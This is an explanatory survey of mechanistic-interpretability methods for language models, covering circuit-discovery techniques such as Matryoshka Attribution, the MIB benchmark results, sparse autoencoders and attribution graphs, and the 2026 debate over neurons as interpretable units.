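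Rounding is a problem if many weights end up near 0.5, because the rounded circuit may behave quite differently from the blend. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem with random noise. Each training step adds a random number to an edge's score, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. For example, a score of 2 with noise of 0.92 becomes 0.95, then 1.04, then exactly 1.

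Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that such methods are hard to tune and can be unstable to train. Each circuit size also needs its own training run, with its own penalty. Gradient methods instead produce a ranking, which researchers can cut off at any size without running the method again.

### One ordering for every circuit size

Matryoshka Attribution is a way of learning a mask that also produces a ranking. It goes like this:

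1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget k, which can be anything from one component to all but one.
3. Convert the scores into weights that add up to k.
4. Run the model with these weights and measure the logit difference.
5. Run a backward pass and adjust the scores so as to increase the logit difference. Then return to step 2.

The conversion in step 3 is called a soft top-k. Each weight is

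α = σ(s + c)

where s is the component's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant c is the same for every component, and the computer searches for the value that makes the weights add up to k. Suppose four components have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score −1 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
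| k = 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| k = 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

A larger budget raises every weight but never changes their order. The budget already fixes how much the mask keeps, so the loss needs no penalty for size. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. For the final circuits, Arora and colleagues take the k highest-scoring components, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

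The best circuit of 50 components may not be a subset of the best circuit of 100, so using a single ordering could give worse circuits at some sizes. Arora and colleagues checked this by training separate masks of different sizes with two older methods. On average, the larger mask contained 97% of the smaller mask's components with one method and 90% with the other. The restriction seems mild, at least for whole heads and MLP blocks.

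Matryoshka Attribution turns out to be closely related to the gradient methods. Write F for the logit difference. From the blending formula, the effect of slightly raising a component's weight is

G = (o − õ) · ∂F/∂o*

which is gradient times input, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient for the component's score is

∂F/∂s = α(1 − α) × (G − Ḡ)

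where Ḡ is a weighted average of G over all components. It appears because the weights have a fixed total, so raising one score lowers the other weights. At the first step all scores are 0, which makes all the weights equal and the factor α(1 − α) the same for everyone. With four components, a budget of 2 and G values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, every weight is 0.5 and the average is 0.4. The gradients are then 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. The first step therefore ranks the components exactly as gradient times input would.

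The only difference from attribution patching is that every component is already partly replaced when the gradient is taken. Averaged over the random budgets, the first step covers the whole path from a fully replaced model to an intact one, which makes it a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the components' weights become unequal and the gradients come from a model in which the low-scoring components are mostly replaced.

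The proof of the link to integrated gradients assumes plain gradient descent, but most of the main experiments used Adam, a common variant that rescales each update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends only on whether a component's G is above or below the average, not on the size of the difference.

### Tasks, models and a private test

Most papers on circuit discovery have tested one or two tasks on one or two models, with their own definitions of faithfulness. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) fixes the tasks, models, counterfactual prompts and measures so that researchers can compare methods directly. It includes the Mary and John sentences and arithmetic because researchers know these tasks well. It adds colour and school science questions to test whether earlier progress carries over to tasks that researchers had not been tuning methods for.

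Participants develop a method on public data, which includes 34,400 training examples for addition but only 110 colour questions. They upload their circuits, or a score for every edge, and the benchmark's server tests them on private data. For the Mary and John task, the private sentences use names and objects that are not in the public ones. The counterfactual for this task replaces the second "John" with a third name, so neither answer is right any more. For multiple-choice questions, the counterfactual changes the order of the answers or the letters that label them.

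The benchmark does not test every model on every task. It tests GPT-2 small only on the Mary and John task. The model answers just 6% of the colour questions correctly, so there would be little to explain on that task.

The benchmark has two measures for circuits. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, they are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

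The performance and distance scores in the GIM comparison are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). A high CPR and a CMD close to 0 are good. According to *MIB*, CPR suits researchers who want to find the components that promote a behaviour, while CMD suits those who want to explain everything the model does on the task, including anything that works against the right answer.

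The faithfulness curve consists of straight lines joining ten points, at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%. At 100% the circuit is the whole model, so its faithfulness is 1. The curve therefore rises from 0 to 1 between 50% and 100%, which gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score close to this on CMD, between 0.68 and 0.75.

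By the same arithmetic, small circuits barely affect CMD, so a method can score almost perfectly without finding one. If its circuits failed completely at sizes up to 1% of the edges and were perfect from 2% onwards, its CMD would be about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is roughly 330 edges, several times the 68 that ACDC kept for the year task.

### The 2025 results

The table gives CMD for the main methods on selected models and tasks. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

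| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Llama-3.1, Mary and John | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With interpolated inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
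| With interpolated activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Edge methods with integrated gradients have distances near zero on the Mary and John sentences and on arithmetic. Interpolating the inputs works best on average across both measures, though its advantage over plain gradients is uneven. It cuts the distance from 0.15 to 0.02 for Qwen on the Mary and John task, but does slightly worse than plain gradients on the harder science questions, where every method performs poorly.

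Circuits made of whole components do badly on the benchmark mainly because it counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a node circuit uses up its edge allowance much faster than an edge circuit. The scores used to choose the components have little to do with it.

Information flow routes, which need no counterfactual prompts, often perform close to chance. They have a lower distance than random circuits in eight of the eleven model-task pairs, but the gap is 0.1 or less in four of those eight, and they are worse than random in the remaining three pairs. *MIB* nevertheless describes them as significantly better than random circuits in most cases.

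A method's rank depends partly on how well it matches the test. The benchmark ablates everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. When *MIB* instead used mean activations to find the edges for GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching's score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29, and constants trained to do as little harm as possible gave 0.30. Those circuits were found with a different ablation from the one in the test, so their scores don't show that they are wrong in general. Information flow routes may suffer from the same mismatch.

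The learned mask in the table comes from a method called uniform gradient sampling. It ties with the gradient methods on GPT-2 small and scores below them on the colour questions, even though it accounts for many edges at once.

### A circuit known by construction

For a naturally trained model, nobody knows the right circuit. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) avoids this problem with a collection of models that implement hand-built circuits. *MIB* follows this approach and trains a model to do the Mary and John task with a circuit chosen in advance, so a method's edge scores can be checked against the true circuit. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing should give. Unlike CPR and CMD, this measure penalizes a method for missing true edges even when leaving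 them out doesn't reduce performance.

Interpolated activations scored highest, at 0.81, followed by the learned mask at 0.74, plain edge attribution patching at 0.73 and interpolated inputs at 0.71. Actually patching each edge scored 0.28, below the random ordering's 0.44.

This result is strange because the gradient methods are supposed to be faster estimates of what real patching measures exactly. *MIB* suggests two reasons why real patching sometimes does badly. It is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

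Neither published reason fully explains the score of 0.28, which means that edges outside the circuit tended to rank above those inside it. Having too few examples adds noise, but noise should pull a ranking's score towards 0.5, not far below it. Testing edges one at a time is a weakness, but edge attribution patching shares it and still scored 0.73. The result also calls for some caution, because random scores got 0.44 rather than 0.5, which shows how far chance alone can move this measure on a single model.

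The methods also rank differently on the known circuit than on the rest of the benchmark. Information flow routes scored 0.71 on it, level with interpolated inputs, although they were close to random on most natural tasks. Real patching scored worst, although it was nearly perfect on GPT-2 small. Hand-built circuits are simple, and a model trained to contain one may not be much like a model that learned the task from text. But this is the only part of the benchmark where the right answer is known.

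### The shared task and a record score

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language, ran the benchmark as a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Most were improvements to existing methods.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined edge pruning with gradient scores. They first used gradient scores as the starting values for the mask. A mask has no signs, so they had to determine separately whether each edge helped or hurt. They then averaged the result with the scores from three gradient methods. On the private test data, across three pairs of model and task, the combination had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for interpolated inputs alone. The average CMD was 0.03 for both.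 They had tuned their edge pruning to minimise CMD minus CPR, which mostly favoured higher CPR because CPR varies by tenths and CMD by hundredths.

Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are chosen after they have been scored. They filtered out edges that scored positive on one sample of the training data and negative on another, and reserved a fixed share of places for the edges with the most positive scores. Their distances were among the lowest in the competition, at 0.01 to 0.04 for the Mary and John sentences, but on the colour questions with Llama-3.1 their distance was 0.45, against 0.14 for interpolated inputs. The path method of Brunello and colleagues was just as uneven, with distances of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. They did not compare running times.

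Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every pair of model and task, by 46% to 343%. In Arora and colleagues' own tests on the validation data, its edge circuits for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences had a CPR of 10.59, compared with 2.02 for interpolated inputs.

Learning seems to account for most of this advantage. When Arora and colleagues turned it off, the average CPR for whole heads and MLP blocks fell from 2.06 to 1.33, about the same as for integrated gradients. The compute required was modest, at 500 backward passes for whole components and 5,000 for edges.

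### What a CPR above 1 means

A circuit with a faithfulness above 1 has a larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the model does. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the fully ablated model's is 0, a circuit with a faithfulness of 10 has a logit difference of 35, so it is very confident and doesn't reproduce the model's output.

A mask over tens of thousands of edges can leave out the negative name movers and other components that reduce the model's performance. It can also mix original and counterfactual signals in combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. Matryoshka Attribution trains its scores to maximise the logit difference, which CPR measures, so its good results on CPR are unsurprising.

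On any given set of circuits, CMD cannot be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1. The circuits that earned the average of 5.6 are therefore at least 4.6 away from the model on the benchmark's own measure of distance, while random circuits are about 0.7 away. (A method can still do well on both measures. Interpolated inputs have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small, which is possible because the benchmark ranks edges by absolute value for CMD, and so tests different circuits.)

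The procedure can also train a circuit to match the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested several losses on ten tasks, using whole heads and MLP blocks. Maximising the logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67, while training to match the model gave 0.98 with KL divergence as the loss and 0.96 with CMD itself. Circuits that behave like the model should score near 1, but an average near 1 can also hide a shortfall at one circuit size and an excess at another.

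Arora and colleagues acknowledge that large circuits dominate CPR and that it has no upper limit, so a very large logit difference at one circuit size can make up for failures at others. They propose a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, averaged so that small circuits count as much as large ones. For edges, ordinary integrated gradients with interpolated inputs average 0.93 on compactness, and the standard version of Matryoshka Attribution averages 0.83. A version of Matryoshka Attribution that uses plain gradient descent and samples small budgets more often reaches 0.94, with a CPR of 5.89. This version leads integrated gradients by a wide margin on CPR but by only 0.01 on compactness.

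The results also depend on which components the test replaces. When Arora and colleagues replaced the top-ranked components instead of the rest, and checked whether the model switched to the counterfactual answer, scores trained for that purpose beat the standard ones. A high standard score is weaker evidence about which components are necessary for the behaviour.

The learned scores pick up things that other methods miss. Most methods rank the same heads as important for the Mary and John sentences, but their rankings differ on head 9.6, one of the three name movers. Matryoshka Attribution, the older masks and AttnLRP rank it highly, while integrated gradients and even real patching put it among the lowest. This is possibly because the backup heads take over when a researcher patches 9.6 alone, whereas a mask also scores it in circuits where some of those backups are already missing. All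 the methods score backup head 11.2 as working against the right answer, so the published list of heads is not a perfect standard.

### Looking for variables inside activations

A circuit identifies the parts that matter but not what their activations represent. The second track of *MIB* tests methods for finding a particular variable inside an activation. The variable comes from a simple algorithm that the model might be following. For two-digit addition, one such variable is the carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more.

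Suppose a researcher thinks that certain directions in the residual stream encode the carry in addition. To test this, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, but sets those directions to their values from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the researcher is right, only the carry changes, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

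The methods differ in how they divide up an activation. The simplest swaps the whole vector. Others learn a mask over its parts, which may be the vector's dimensions or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a few features from a large dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains new directions specifically to make the swaps work. The table gives the average score over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

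| Method | Position of the right answer, colour questions (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carry (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS comes first, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the answer to build its directions. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain dimensions, and often did worse, even though researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope that their features will be more natural units than the raw numbers. The test used autoencoders from two public collections and covered only variables that researchers had already proposed, so it doesn't show whether such features help discover new ones.

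Arora and colleagues found some related evidence in circuits for agreement and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1. Integrated gradients had an average compactness of 0.60 with MLP neurons and 0.57 with sparse autoencoder features, for the same shares of components kept.

No method convincingly found the carry variable. Scores were at chance for Gemma-2 and not much better for Llama-3.1. *MIB* suggests that the models may add without a carry variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can isolate.

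The Mary and John circuit gave clearer results. Wang and colleagues had found that its four S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the repeated name and the name itself. *MIB* tried to separate these two signals. The best split by whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10. Directions learned within the heads separated the signals better, reducing the squared error for the name signal from 2.82 to 2.08, so the heads specialise only partly.

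In the shared task, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. In Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. The score for the carry did not improve (53, against 54 for ordinary DAS). Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have, so these gains need further checks before they are treated as discoveries about Llama.

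## Neurons, learned features and attribution graphs

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are too coarse to represent a single concept. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and contributes to almost every prediction, so we learn little about what it did on a prompt from knowing that it mattered there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of both heads and MLP blocks in *Circuit Tracing*, because each plays many unrelated roles across ordinary text.

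Researchers long believed that neurons, the obvious smaller unit, also mix concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

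The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the readings for the other two are −0.5, and a nonlinear function can turn those negative readings into zero. When the second and third are present together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. So the method works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

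*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, the observation it is meant to explain. Suppose two neurons represent only two concepts, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions don't interfere and there are no more concepts than neurons, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. A neuron that responds to more than one concept is therefore not proof of superposition.

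### Learned features and their errors

If concepts are directions, researchers can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes a longer list of feature activations

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a learned matrix, the two b terms are learned constants, and g is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries at zero. A second learned matrix turns f back into an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for active features, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

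A transcoder is similar in structure to an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore approximates the block's computation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the activation it is given.

Neither network is exact. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and two features are active, one with direction (1, 1) and strength 2, the other with direction (1, 0) and strength 0.8. The reconstruction is (2.8, 2), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0). A later layer that multiplies the first number by 10 would turn that 0.2 into an error of 2. A circuit drawn over the features explains only what the model does with the reconstruction. Researchers can drop the error, which changes the model, or keep it as an extra component that nobody can interpret.

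These errors made models' predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

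Features that are easy to label can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. On the *MIB* benchmark, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain dimensions of the model's hidden vectors at isolating known variables.

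### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output for one prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built an early version by inserting autoencoders and transcoders into GPT-2 small. This made the paths through MLP blocks and through the values that attention heads copy strictly linear, so the method could calculate contributions exactly.

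Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_{k→l} · a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→l} holds the vectors they write at layer l. The researchers trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, with up to 30 million. The largest ones had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%, with an average of 88 and 235 features active per token.

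Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers left out easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident.) That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they build a corrected version and trace the graph through it:

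1. Run the original model and save its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, and add back the exact error the transcoder made at each point on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their saved values. The corrected model now gives exactly the original's output.
4. Compute the weight of every edge between active features.
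5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The edge weight in step 4 is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source s, and w(s → t) is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, with all the nonlinear parts held constant. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "state" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2, and an error term that adds 0.4. The edges are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and they add up to the feature's whole input of 3.0. The error term has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

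For pruning, the method takes the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The "Dallas" edge becomes 0.67. If the "Texas" feature in turn supplies half of the output's input, then the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. With A now standing for the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

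Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Error terms leave more unexplained than pruning does. In one example graph, before pruning, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the input tokens, and 39% came from error terms. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

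The corrected model can also match the original's output while computing it differently, which is why step 7 matters. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on later features. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew quickly over further layers, so a single link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain of links.

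Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model does pass the signal along layer by layer.

### Relevance propagation with a trained dictionary

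An edge in an attribution graph is an activation times a gradient, computed with the model's attention weights and normalisation scales held constant. Relevance propagation with constant attention uses the same calculation, and in both methods the incoming shares add up to the quantity they explain. The methods differ in the MLP block, where relevance propagation uses the block's own neurons and an attribution graph replaces them with features that a separate network has learned. Using the neurons requires no training and adds no reconstruction error, but the learned features may be easier to name.

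*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes relevance patching (RelP) as gradient attribution on a replacement model. This model swaps each nonlinear operation for a linear one and needs no transcoder.

Both methods also fail to explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph linked the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but did not show that heads attend there because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

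### Circuits made of plain neurons

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so it is worthwhile only if the dictionary does better than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons and found that transcoders did clearly better on all their measures. But they selected neurons by activation, setting those below a threshold to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* objects that they never ran the simplest comparison, which would keep their gradient-based tracing and replace only the transcoder features with neurons.

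Another problem with earlier comparisons is that many used the entries of the MLP block's output vector as "neurons". Each entry is a weighted sum of all the neuron activations in the block. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors using single neurons for particular roles. The second matrix multiplication then mixes the activations, and nothing favors one set of axes over another in the resulting output vector.

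The paper tested both choices on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. The sentences followed four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two, gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons also gave small circuits when the method used only the original sentences, without counterfactuals.

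So the advantage of learned features in earlier work came at least partly from a weak baseline. This result is limited to simple sentences and public autoencoders, though additional tests on two Gemma 2 models agreed with it. The circuits are also less compact once the connections are included. A person can read through 200 neurons, but starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read.

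### From Dallas to Austin

Both approaches have been used on the same two-step question, so it is a useful check on whether they agree. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these two steps. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals.

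*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, the researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely tokens. They then picked 23 by hand, using descriptions that another language model had written.

| | Transcoder graph | Neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
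| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units | Features from a dictionary of 30 million | The model's own MLP neurons |
| Middle step | A group of "Texas" features | Two "Texas" neurons |
| Change to the middle step | Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Suppress "Texas" |
| New answer | Sacramento | The capital of another state |
| Evidence for a "say a capital" step | Suppressing the group leads to answers that are not capitals | Changing one neuron makes the state the top answer in most of 50 questions |

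The California swap is the stronger test of the middle step because it predicts one particular answer. Suppressing "Texas" shows that the model needs something there to output Austin, but many kinds of damage could produce a wrong capital. The neuron study had one negative result, in which scaling the "state" group never changed the top answer at any strength the researchers tried, from −4 to 4 times the normal activation.

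The agreement is less independent than it looks, because both methods hold attention constant and the people who sorted the 23 neurons into six groups knew which groups the transcoder study had found. Still, the interventions were on the original models, and two different models, analyzed with different kinds of unit, both seem to use Texas as an intermediate step. For this question, finding that step did not require a trained dictionary.

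It is also a favourable case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say that researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the graphs.

### The new case for neurons

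By late 2026, some researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. The argument spread after Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October. A neuron in a modern MLP block can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

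Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few small MLP blocks, called experts, to run for each token. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

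They then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For many examples, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron may have a single mode even if the texts that activate it look different, since those texts may require the same computation.

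Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a language model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also ablated the neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

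In the same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a research programme run by Anthropic, approached the question by studying neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading internal vectors as words, to examine the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two prompts with little in common, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name John, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

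In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Earlier researchers had found that facts were spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

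### What the older evidence showed

The case against using neurons as the units of explanation in language models rested partly on low interpretability scores. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0. That year, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

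Cammarata now blames small or badly designed networks and weak tools for these results. The last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied circuits, had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If superposition were an unavoidable result of having too few neurons, the improved architecture should not have helped so much.

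Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" if one sees only the end of training. This history is plausible for that neuron, but such explanations make the 90% figure hard to test, because one can connect almost any two uses with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata also concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include.

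Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure does not contradict the older observations either. They counted how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, while the earlier studies found that neurons are active on unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron fits both descriptions. Knowing what a neuron adds may well be more useful for tracing a circuit, but explaining why the neuron was active still requires looking at its inputs.

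In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both camps could be partly right. On this view, the residual stream holds extra concepts because it has to carry so much information, but MLP neurons do not, because packing concepts everywhere would cause too much interference. That would fit the hundredfold gap between circuits of neuron activations and circuits of MLP outputs, since the outputs go straight into the residual stream. However, this view rests on an argument about what models need rather than on measurements of what they do.

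### How many neurons, and on which text?

Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

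The study also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a block that runs on every token. With its neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original count. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%. These numbers cover everything the model does with a token, so they don't conflict with finding 257 neurons for one question. They show that understanding a whole forward pass neuron by neuron would take far more work than tracing one answer.

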